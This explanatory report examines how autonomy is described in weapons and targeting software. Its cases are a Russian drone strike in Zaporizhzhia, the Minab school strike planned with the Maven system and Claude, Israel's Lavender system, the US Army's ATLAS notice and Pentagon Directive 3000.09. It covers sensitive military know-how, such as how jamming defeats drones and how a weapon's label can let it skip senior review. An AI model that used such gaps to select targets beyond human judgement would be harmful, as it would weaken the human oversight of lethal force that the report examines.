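| An antenna for video and commands | A person could have steered the drone | Whether anyone did, all the way to the target |
| A spool of optical fibre | A pilot flew it by cable | Whether software took over at the end |
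| No antenna and no fibre | Nobody could steer it or call it off after launch | Whether it selected a target or flew to a fixed point |
| A camera and a computing module | Software processed images in flight | Whether it did so to navigate, to track a marked target or to search for one |
| Stored pictures of terrain | People planned a route to a particular place | What the drone did on arrival |
| Recognition code with a list of target types | The drone could select among objects | Whether that function was on during this flight |
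| A log of what the software detected and tracked | The drone selected a particular object, and when | Why people sent it there |

A weapon can be autonomous without an expensive chip. Kryzhanivska (2026), in a December issue of *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia's autonomous guidance systems run on hobbyist computers such as the Raspberry Pi 4, or a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100. A reporter who looks only for an Nvidia logo could miss them.

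Wreckage is an uneven sample because a drone that works as intended usually destroys much of its own evidence. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned a good deal from drones that failed to explode. A finding may therefore come from a different drone of the same type as the one that did the killing.

### Was it "guided entirely by AI"?

The San Juan Daily Star in Puerto Rico reprinted Kramer's report under the headline "A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI." The headline is probably right about the steering, since no pilot flew the Molniya, but it leaves out the people who sent the drone to the petrol station and their part in deciding what to attack. Kramer describes that part in the fourth paragraph.

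Applying the three questions from the quadcopter example gives a fuller answer. People chose the petrol station before launch, and the software probably chose the tanks once the drone was close. Nobody could have stopped the attack after launch. Neither the people nor the software chose the three who died, because the drone hit a wall on the way to its target.

A drone flying to preset coordinates could have hit the same wall. The lack of a pilot still mattered, because a person watching the video might have steered round the building or turned away on seeing a young woman running, though a pilot might also have carried on. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming these drones at pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, and people picked such places. A rule against autonomous targeting, such as some writers called for after the strike, would not have stopped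 Russia from sending a piloted drone to the same place.

Whether the software "selected the target" depends partly on how broadly "target" is defined. If the target was the petrol station, people selected it and the software only worked out where to hit it. If the target was a tank, people supplied a location and a type of object, and the software selected the tank. The second reading fits the ICRC's definition better, because the drone was matching sensor data against a general profile and nobody had marked a particular tank. The case is still closer to the boundary of that definition than Bakhmut, where, by Kokhanovskyy's account, people had specified only an area.

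The phrase "in the loop" is ambiguous in the same way. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), a short Semafor item, said experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted "without a human in the loop". But if the petrol station was the target, a human was arguably in the loop by the standard that the Congressional Research Service applies to fire-and-forget missiles, because people had chosen the station.

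Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called it "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". He was stressing that people decided in advance what the drone would look for, which does not necessarily contradict Bondar or mean that the drone was not autonomous. However, readers could take "preprogrammed" to mean that people had entered the exact point of impact. Kramer explains that software of this kind learns its rules from examples, so nobody can fully predict what it will do.

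Some summaries were wrong, not just ambiguous. ZN.ua's *Повністю автономний дрон-вбивця випробувано в Україні* (2026) says that the minicomputer, not a person, decided to strike the petrol station. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), another AI-generated entry, says that the drone "independently" selected and struck the station. People had selected the station, and the drone never reached it. The headline of Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) is easier to defend if read literally, but it suggests that the three people were the target.

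Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*, a Norwegian news-agency item, handled the same material better. The headline attributes the finding to Ukraine, and the text explains in two sentences that the military programmed the approximate destination before the AI took over.

### Jammed drones over Kyiv

In December 2026, jamming led to cases that are harder to classify. Russia was launching jet-powered drones at Kyiv in daylight, and one Ukrainian analyst estimated that it sent 60 to 65 in 48 hours. On 3 December, one hit the roof of a shopping centre and killed at least four people.

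Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, said that jamming had left the drones choosing targets with their on-board systems, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026). In *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen to be*, Stanovych (2026) instead reported him as saying that the drones struck wherever they were. *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, suggests that he meant both. A jammed drone running the standard program keeps searching for a target while it has fuel, whereas one running another program strikes anywhere.

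A drone that searches and then dives on a building has selected a target, whereas one that dives because it is lost has followed a fixed rule, and neither a person nor the software has picked the building it hits. Beskrestnov's general explanation does not show which happened at the shopping centre. The people who launched the drone may well have chosen a different target either way, so a reporter who knows the intended target still does not know why the drone hit the shopping centre.

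### Assuming that there was a pilot

After the Libya story, an editor has good reason to be suspicious of reports about "killer robots". *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line* (Noone, 2026), a BBC Science Focus article, opens with Russian soldiers near Dobropillya who never heard "the robots that killed them". A few lines later, it says that drone operators were controlling all five machines, three in the air and two on the ground. Someone who reads enough stories like this may start to assume that a person is always controlling the weapon.

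Most drones in Ukraine have a human operator, so that assumption will usually be right, but it would have been wrong about the Molniya. An editor who, out of caution, changed "autonomous" to "remote-controlled" in a report on Zaporizhzhia without checking would have introduced a factual error.

The assumption can also get people killed, because many drone detectors work by picking up radio signals between a drone and its pilot and cannot detect a drone that transmits nothing. In his warning of 3 July, Beskrestnov told people in Zaporizhzhia that a detector would no longer save them.

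Investigators who assume a drone had a pilot will look for a crew and a control signal, and may never read the drone's computer. In Zaporizhzhia, the computer held the best evidence of what people had prepared the drone to attack.

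## The Minab school strike and software that helps choose targets

The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia carried its own target-recognition software. A decision-support system works at headquarters, where it proposes or ranks targets for people, who then order the strike with other weapons. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed about 120 children. The planners had used a decision-support system called Maven, but people had approved the target, and the missiles flew to coordinates that officers had given them. In September, some news outlets nonetheless ran headlines saying that the Pentagon blamed AI.

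### From data to missile

The American company Palantir makes the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon gave it long-term status in March 2026, and it supported almost all of about 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus.

Planning an attack on a fixed site starts with records of possible targets. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) labels buildings as military targets or not, and US Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war, keeps a list of possible targets compiled over decades. Maven combines such records with radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications to give staff a single view of the battlefield. It can also suggest targets and help staff rank them. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, compares this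 to a food-delivery app recommending dishes. Anthropic's language model, Claude, scans and summarises documents for the system.

People are supposed to review the targets before a strike. Military lawyers examine the list, and in the last 24 to 48 hours other reviewers check that each target is still legitimate. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven also helps plan the attack by identifying the unit best placed to strike and proposing munitions and directions of attack. A commander approves the strike, and a crew launches the weapon.

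Neither Maven nor the Tomahawk missiles that hit the school count as autonomous weapons under the ICRC's definition. Maven does not apply force, and the missiles struck a target that people had selected before launch. Those people could have taken the school off the target list at any time until the missiles were launched.

It is less clear what it means for Maven to "suggest" a target. The Decoder wrote that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" and helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Suggesting a target could mean finding a place nobody had considered or moving a known place up a list, and at Minab it seems to have meant the second. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026)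 summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review. The officials said staff entered the site, already labelled as a military facility, into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.

The school's mistaken label was years old and came from a database, which limits the relevance of a statistic that critics of Maven might cite. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), which Air Force Times also carried, reports that Maven is roughly 60% accurate at identifying objects. That figure would be alarming if Maven had misidentified the school as a barracks from a picture.

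### How the school stayed on the list

The school building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that a fence separated it from the base by 2016. By 2018 the school had brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019, but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building as a military target when it reached Central Command, whose officers used that data to create the coordinates for the strike.

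Counts of the dead vary. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, lists at least 157 people killed. Bloomberg counted at least 123 children killed, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

Officials also told reporters that warnings had been ignored. Cohen reported in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN, July) that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

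Bloomberg's sources also cited over-reliance on AI. They said some users at Central Command had expected Maven to flag stale or contradictory records, although it was unclear why.

The last two explanations differ on whether software detected that the records were old. In one, it did, and senior commanders overrode the alerts. In the other, Maven's users relied on it for checks that it did not do. Both may have happened, since the accounts concern different people. Neither Cohen nor Torpey makes clear whether the alerts appeared in Maven itself.

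The outdated record is by far the best supported of the three explanations, since anyone can compare the satellite images with the label. The other two depend on anonymous officials, who may want to protect their own agencies. The claim about over-reliance is the hardest to check, because it concerns what staff believed a program would do. It also emerged only in September, whereas in March officials had told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Both accounts could be true, since Maven may have played no part in the original mistake but still have given people a reason not to look for it.

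### What the companies and the Pentagon have said

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was primarily responsible for the quality of the data. Nothing published so far contradicts Palantir's claim about fault, if "fault" means that the software malfunctioned. After the strike, the company added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and they have reportedly caught some anomalies already. Erfan (2026) argues in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* that these features fixed exactly the kind of gap that investigators had described. They are at least good evidence that Maven could have made such a check in February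 if somebody had asked for one.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in June that he did not know whether or how the military had used Claude to select targets in Iran. He also said that a human makes the final decision. Amnesty International USA accused him of being quick to shift blame to an unnamed human. His statement is probably true, but it leaves out how much Claude or Maven had already shaped the choice before the human made it.

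The Pentagon had still not released its findings on 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Members of Congress say that a general from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command has held on to it since. A US official told Cohen that the report was delayed because the failures went back years and needed further examination. President Trump first said that Iran had hit the school. He later accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but doubted that a report could be conclusive.

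In September, a separate inquiry by a UN fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission said that American forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target and had acted recklessly. The Pentagon declined to comment.

### "Pentagon Blames AI"

Two days after Bloomberg published its investigation, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) named only AI in its headline. The subheading named outdated intelligence and cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm. Erfan's newsletter had almost the same headline, but its text describes "three separate failures". A French technology site went further with *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, which says investigators found that Palantir's AI caused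 the strike. The site's summary says only that excessive use of Maven contributed.

"Pentagon Blames AI" is wrong in two ways. The Pentagon has published no findings, so the blame comes from officials speaking anonymously. Those officials also criticised people's over-reliance on the software, rather than the software itself. Torpey's headline says that "overreliance" on Palantir's technology "contributed", which avoids both errors and is only a few words longer.

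Other headlines are harder to call false. O'Connor's headline is that AI "betrayed" Trump's war, but the article cites former officials who thought the systems had largely performed as programmed and that people may have been unable to keep up. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) is a literally accurate title, since AI did assist, but the article's summary calls the outdated record the basic problem. In March, Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* named the right cause, then continued "as Pentagon Fights for Autonomous Weapons". Both stories were in the news, but a reader who saw them in one sentence could easily think an autonomous weapon had hit the school. Truthdig's *Release the Minab Report* included the question "Did Grok Help Kill 168 Children?", which makes no claim but gives readers a named chatbot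 to suspect.

None of these headlines says that a machine launched the missiles, whereas reporters on Libya stated that a drone had attacked on its own. The mistake about Minab is mostly about cause, because writers blamed the strike on the least certain of several contributing factors. When much less was known, the Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026) mentioned both suspected causes in four words, with a question mark.

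### The people behind the old record

Less than three weeks after the strike, Albergotti argued in an article that critics had rushed to blame AI for a failure by the thousands of people who gather intelligence and build target lists. Blaming AI is convenient for anyone who failed to update the database, passed on the old label or approved the target despite a warning. It also draws attention away from decisions made well before the war. Staff working on civilian harm across the Pentagon had fallen by about 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these staff reviewed the Minab site before the launch.

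This kind of error has happened without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA gave the military bad targeting data based on old maps, and American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The planners assumed the agency had verified the site. The school in Minab would have been mislabeled even if Central Command had planned the strikes with paper files.

Albergotti goes too far when he writes that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. Image-comparison software might well have spotted the new walls and entrance, but by his own account reviewers would have had to notice an anomaly before asking for a comparison, so it is a poor safeguard against anomalies that nobody notices. Maven did process the record and recommended the site. Albergotti's sources also spoke in March, before the reports of ignored alerts and misplaced trust in the software. Those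 reports add to the case against the people involved, but they also make it hard to leave Maven out of the explanation.

### How much a human decision is worth

The opposite argument is that a human did decide, but that this may not mean much. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review targets, which makes meaningful human control harder to ensure. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, warned Albergotti of a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review". Neither was describing the review of the school, but the pace of the war gives their worry some support.

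American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. The total reached 5,500 by 11 March, according to a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The first day's pace was therefore more than double the average over the following days. Bloomberg's sources said this pace left less time for additional confirmations, and that Maven had cut some work on target lists from hours to minutes.

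These figures don't show that anyone approved the school in 86 seconds. Many people review targets in parallel, they can start days before the attack, and no public account says how long anyone spent on Minab. More time would also have done little for a reviewer who had only the old record. Someone with a recent satellite picture, or ten minutes to search the web, might have found the school. How well a reviewer can catch mistakes therefore depends on what they can see and are told to check, as well as how much time they have.

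Reporting on an Israeli system gives more detail about how people approved individual targets. Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for an investigation published in April 2024 in *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli and Palestinian outlet. They described Lavender, a system that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants and had marked as many as 37,000 as suspects early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an attack. He mainly checked that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings.

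At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. The officers said the army knew from a sample that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time, which would mean some 3,700 people if the rate held for the whole list. By this account, people were in the loop for every attack, but checking a target's sex could catch a woman marked by mistake and not the most likely error, a male civilian marked as a fighter.

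The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. In a statement published by The Guardian, it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack. It said that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the requirements of international law. The statement and the officers' accounts conflict on what Lavender was, but they conflict less than they seem to on how targets were reviewed, because the military described its rules and the officers described what they did under pressure. Six anonymous officers cannot establish how the whole army behaved, but their description is specific and most of it reflects badly on them, so it deserves more weight than a general statement of procedure.

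As the officers described it, Lavender had a larger part in choosing targets than Maven did at Minab, because it produced names from patterns in data, while Maven received a site that people had already listed. Both are decision-support systems, and people ordered the attacks in both cases, so a rule that a person must approve every strike would have changed nothing. Human Rights Watch (2026) goes slightly further, asking that nobody make targeting decisions solely on the basis of automated or AI-generated recommendations. That would rule out the 20-second approvals, if the officer's account is right. It is less clear that this rule would have saved the school, because the approval there also rested on a DIA record.

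There is little sign so far that faster analysis spares civilians, though supporters of these systems can reply that it might if armed forces used it for that purpose. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars analysis of early American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia, found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm and reported that civilian harm rose after its introduction. This does not prove that the software caused the rise, because other things about a military campaign can change at the same time.

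Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, and so don't get them. He thought "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards" matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. After a strike as serious as the one on Minab, DIA analysts would normally review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered this review by early July, though a US official said the separate investigation had replaced it. The sources also said that Central Command had shared what investigators learned with only a handful of officers, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran.

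## What buyers and overseers are told: the ATLAS programme and claims of autonomy

The officers who approved the strike on the school in Minab relied on an old label in a database. Officials who buy weapons, and the legislators who oversee them, also rely on labels, because they often read a description of a machine long before anyone can watch it work. Many of these descriptions call a machine "autonomous" without making clear whether it navigates, aims or chooses whom to attack.

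### A notice about tanks

In February 2019 the US Army invited companies and academics to an industry day for ATLAS, the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System. It wanted software to help crews of tanks and other ground combat vehicles find and aim at targets. In the notice, the Army asked for "autonomous target acquisition technology", which it planned to connect to the vehicle's fire control, the equipment that aims the gun. *US Army clarifies its killer robot plans* (Sophos News, 2019) quotes the Army's goal to "acquire, identify, and engage targets at least 3X faster" than crews could by hand.

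To acquire a target is to locate it, so the first phrase described a narrow job. "Engage" is more ambiguous. Soldiers use it to mean attack, so the sentence could mean that the system would fire, or that a crew using it would fire sooner.

On 26 February the news site Quartz ran the story under the headline "The US Army Wants to Turn Tanks Into AI-Powered Killing Machines". The alarming part was "AI-powered", since tanks are already built to kill. The article itself included the Army's statement that it did not plan to replace soldiers with machines. The trade press was not much clearer. Defense Daily's headline was "Army Holding Industry Day In March For New Autonomous Weapon Targeting Program", in which "autonomous" could describe either the weapon or the targeting.

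Defense One's *US Military Changing ‘Killing Machine’ Robo-tank Program After Controversy* (2019) reported that the Army soon amended its notice. The news digest OODA Loop repeated an official's remark that ATLAS was not about "putting the machine in a position to kill anybody". According to Boing Boing, the Army said in the new text that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon functions remained subject to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The Army also promised there to evaluate every use of AI in the programme.

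Gizmodo noticed that the Army had added this text without changing the original wording, which still included the request for "autonomous" technology and the goal of engaging targets three times faster. The machine hadn't changed either, since the Army was still collecting ideas for it. Quartz's *When is a killer robot tank not a killer robot tank?* still described the aim as giving tanks the ability to identify and engage targets "on their own", which was one possible reading of a sentence the Army hadn't changed.

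The Army later changed the name. In its video *Army Test-Drives Advanced Targeting System*, ATLAS stands for Advanced Targeting and Lethality *Aided* System. The video's description refers to automating manual tasks so that a crew can engage three targets in the time it normally takes to engage one. The speed goal is the same as in 2019, but this wording makes clear that the crew engages the targets. The Army might have avoided much of the trouble if it had worded the first notice this way.

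The directive does not require that a human decide, or be able to veto, every use of lethal force, but some reporters took the amendment as assurance that it did. Army Technology wrote that under the directive a human decides every use of lethal action, and OODA Loop wrote that armed machines must be subject to a human veto. *U.S. Army Clarifies Rules on Autonomous Armed Robots* (2019), which the Defense Department information centre DSIAC reposted from an outside publication, said that humans would always have the final decision.

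### What the directive requires

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. The current version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December.

The directive classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if a supervisor can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Such a group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model. A drone sent to attack any tank of that model is therefore autonomous, even though a person chose the model.

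A semi-autonomous weapon may on its own find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected and choose when to fire. Nearly everything in the ATLAS notice fits this category, provided a crew member selects each target.

Most autonomous weapons need two rounds of approval from senior officials, in addition to ordinary testing and legal review. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the armed forces field it, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. In both rounds the officials check, among other things, that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the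 use of force". The design must also keep attacks within the time and area the commander intends or, if that isn't possible, make the weapon stop or request more input. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from the senior review and does not cover others at all. The table applies the directive's wording to machines like those in the earlier cases.

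| Machine | Place in the directive | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack drone that a pilot steers through an optical fibre until impact | Probably outside it, as a munition an operator guides by hand | No |
| Drone with terminal guidance to a target an operator has marked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Drone sent to search an area for a type of target | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles while the crew supervises | Autonomous, but exempt as a defence of people on board | No |
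| Landmine | Outside it | No |
| Maven, the targeting software used before the Minab strike | Probably outside it, as it is not a weapon | No |

A single quadcopter could move through the first three rows, from outside the directive to the strictest review, as its makers add software.

### No ban, and no "human in the loop"

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons, though many people believe it does. The Congressional Research Service contradicts "a number of news reports" on this point, and the review procedure would make little sense if there were a ban. Contrary to another common belief, the policy does not require every American weapon to have a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 directive, pointed out that the phrase had never appeared in Pentagon policy. The directive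 does not use it either.

"Appropriate levels of human judgment" is a looser standard. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires people to be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not to control the weapon by hand. An American government paper from 2018 called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. A commander who understands a search drone, picks an area with no civilians in it and launches the drone for a limited time might meet the standard without approving any individual strike. The Pentagon kept the phrase in 2023. It had been central to the American position in UN talks, according to the annotated text from CNAS (2023), a Washington research centre.

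Officials make this mistake too. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS that, according to the directive, the department has always kept a person in the loop when it uses autonomous functions (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That misdescribes the directive, which defines weapons that need no further human intervention and sets out how officials can approve them. The statement may still be accurate about practice. Just Security knew of no reports that American forces were using fully autonomous weapons for attack, but also of no direct statement from the Pentagon that they weren't. A reporter who printed the official's claim without reading the directive would, at best, be presenting current practice as a rule.

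### How a label can avoid a review

Whether a weapon needs the senior review can depend on what its users intend. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no mode in which they are "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". Just Security writes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but that armed forces field them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". The Altius drone may be an example. The exemption's wording seems to let the Pentagon skip the senior review for such a drone if it intends to use the drone only with an operator approving each target, even if the drone carries software that selects targets.

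Semi-autonomous weapons still go through testing and legal review. Officials are supposed to record why a weapon is exempt before development and again before fielding. Commanders need fresh approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that goes beyond its exemption. These rules work if the people applying them know that the target-selection function exists. If a programme office describes a drone as "remotely operated", a commander might have no reason to ask what it would do after losing its link, and a tester might never try the function.

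Outsiders are unlikely to catch such an omission. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for more transparent reviews and limits on waivers, and noted that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has been actively involved in using armed drones.

Congress has better access to information. The secretary of defense must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days. Until the end of 2029, the secretary must also send them a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A newer law also requires notice of any waiver. But a weapon the Pentagon has classed as semi-autonomous would presumably not appear in the yearly report, so the committees could question its label only if they already knew about it.

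### Drones sold as autonomous

The opposite error, overestimating a weapon's autonomy, can leave a buyer with one that fails in combat. A company that calls a drone autonomous may mean that it flies a route by itself, that it can finish an attack on a target somebody has marked, or that it can search for targets alone. If the enemy jams the radio before the operator has marked a target, only the third kind can still find one. The first may reach the area and have nothing to attack. To find out which kind is on offer, a buyer could run tests that cut the radio link soon after launch, near the target but before anyone has marked it, and after the software has locked on.

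Sellers have little reason to explain the difference. Just Security argues that defence contractors often describe products "in whatever terms win procurement contracts", even when this makes them less clear to the soldiers who will use them. Anduril, for instance, has promoted "teams of low-cost autonomous systems under the command of a single human operator". This could mean that the operator approves every strike or only assigns an area, a large difference when several drones find targets at once. The Turkish company STM advertised an "autonomous and precise hit" from its Kargu drones but, according to Just Security, states that a human operator fully performs the Kargu-2's precision strikes.

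Just Security's criticism is plausible, and Annett and colleagues warn of the same danger, but neither source names a buyer whom such a description misled or documents a procurement failure. Anduril's public descriptions of the Altius were inconsistent, but a military customer would normally learn more than the public. The danger is a reasonable inference from ambiguous advertising and from how jamming works.

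The Pentagon also uses the word "autonomous" loosely in naming its own organisations. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reported on a new manager for "unmanned offensive and defensive systems", under a headline that called them "autonomous systems". "Unmanned" means only that nobody is on board, so it covers a drone that a pilot steers all the way. In September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of "autonomous and robotic" equipment (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its approved mission, according to a memo of 30 November, is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

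Putting all these machines under one commander may be sensible, since they need similar factories, repairs and training. But Congress cannot tell from the name how much of the command's money would buy weapons that select their own targets. The officials setting up the command plan to discuss its purchasing powers with Congress by 31 December, which would be a good time for legislators to ask for that figure.

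### Describing each part of the machine

Annett and colleagues want the Pentagon to adopt standard definitions of automatic, remote, semi-autonomous and autonomous functions, and to use them in doctrine, training and purchasing. They say acquisition documents should specify how far an unmanned system is automatic, remotely controlled or autonomous whenever one is proposed or evaluated. They also recommend describing machines subsystem by subsystem, including in technical documents and briefings.

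For a drone with terminal guidance, such a document might state that the navigation software can adapt the route without a radio link, that an operator must select the target by remote control, and that the final approach is automatic. A buyer would then know that jamming the link before the operator selects a target would probably defeat the drone. If the makers later added software that could select targets, they would have to change the entry for target selection, which should prompt officials to ask whether the drone now needed a senior review.

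This would be a clear improvement on a single label, though ATLAS shows that naming the subsystem isn't always enough. The Army's notice applied "autonomous" to a particular function, target acquisition, but the trouble was that it didn't say who would engage the targets. Annett and colleagues partly address this by asking that the standard definitions emphasise who or what has the authority to decide. A document would be more useful if it also recorded whether anyone could stop the weapon after launch, because drones with the same software can differ in whether they accept an abort command.

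It would also help if the definitions matched the directive's. Annett and colleagues call a simple rule-based system automatic even if it fires without an operator, but the directive may class it as autonomous. A programme office could therefore write "automatic" in its documents, correctly by the paper's definition, and still give reviewers the wrong idea of whether the weapon needed their approval.

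### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the permitted uses of Anthropic's AI model Claude, which the military was already using. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a new Pentagon policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to sign such terms. According to Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, insisted on prohibiting use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

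On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) records that Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it. The Pentagon formally notified Anthropic on 4 March. Rosen calls the move unprecedented against an American company.

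WBUR (2026), a Boston radio station, described Anthropic's limit as applying to weapons that "do not need human oversight to launch attacks". That clearly covers a drone sent to search an area with no radio link. It less clearly covers a weapon that fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it, because the weapon may not need that oversight to fire. The directive treats such a weapon as autonomous. As WBUR described it, the limit would not have kept Claude out of the planning for Minab, where people approved the target.

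The Pentagon's argument was mainly about who should decide how the technology is used, rather than what "fully autonomous weapon" meant. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, held that the government should have the final say on its own use of the technology, not individual companies, a person familiar with the talks told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Under the directive, senior officials can approve a fully autonomous weapon. Anthropic wanted to rule out its models' use in such weapons whatever those officials decided, so the two sides could have agreed on a definition and still had the same dispute.

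The directive allows what Anthropic wanted to exclude, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. A promise to obey the law and follow current policy therefore gave the company less than a clause in its contract would have. People who wrongly believe that the directive requires a human in the loop will find this dispute hard to follow, because Anthropic will seem to have demanded something the Pentagon had already promised.

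### The order to rewrite the policy

Three months after the formal notice to Anthropic, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, set a 90-day deadline of 3 September and required a review every year after that. It also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend. Companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies can lose their contracts. According to the introduction published with Nguyen and Horowitz's assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations, many people saw this clause as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

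The memorandum defines "controllability" and "steerability" but not "autonomous weapon", so the definition of that term still depends on the directive. Just Security has called on the Pentagon to clarify "specific target group". A commander might send a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation that scatters before they arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander selected. CSIS proposes the larger change of treating the whole chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That could bring software such as Maven under the directive.

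DefenseScoop (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of rewriting the policy on a "compressed" timetable. Michael Horowitz was less worried. He had rejected the label "killer robot" for the Dallas machine in 2016 and later oversaw the directive's 2023 update at the Pentagon. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but thought Congress should write into law the human role in decisions about force.

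A Senate defence bill would partly do that. NOTUS reported in June that the bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and would write some of the directive's testing rules into law. It would also forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The senators took that phrase from the directive, and neither the directive nor the bill specifies what such judgement would involve.

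## Why reporters and the public merge the three

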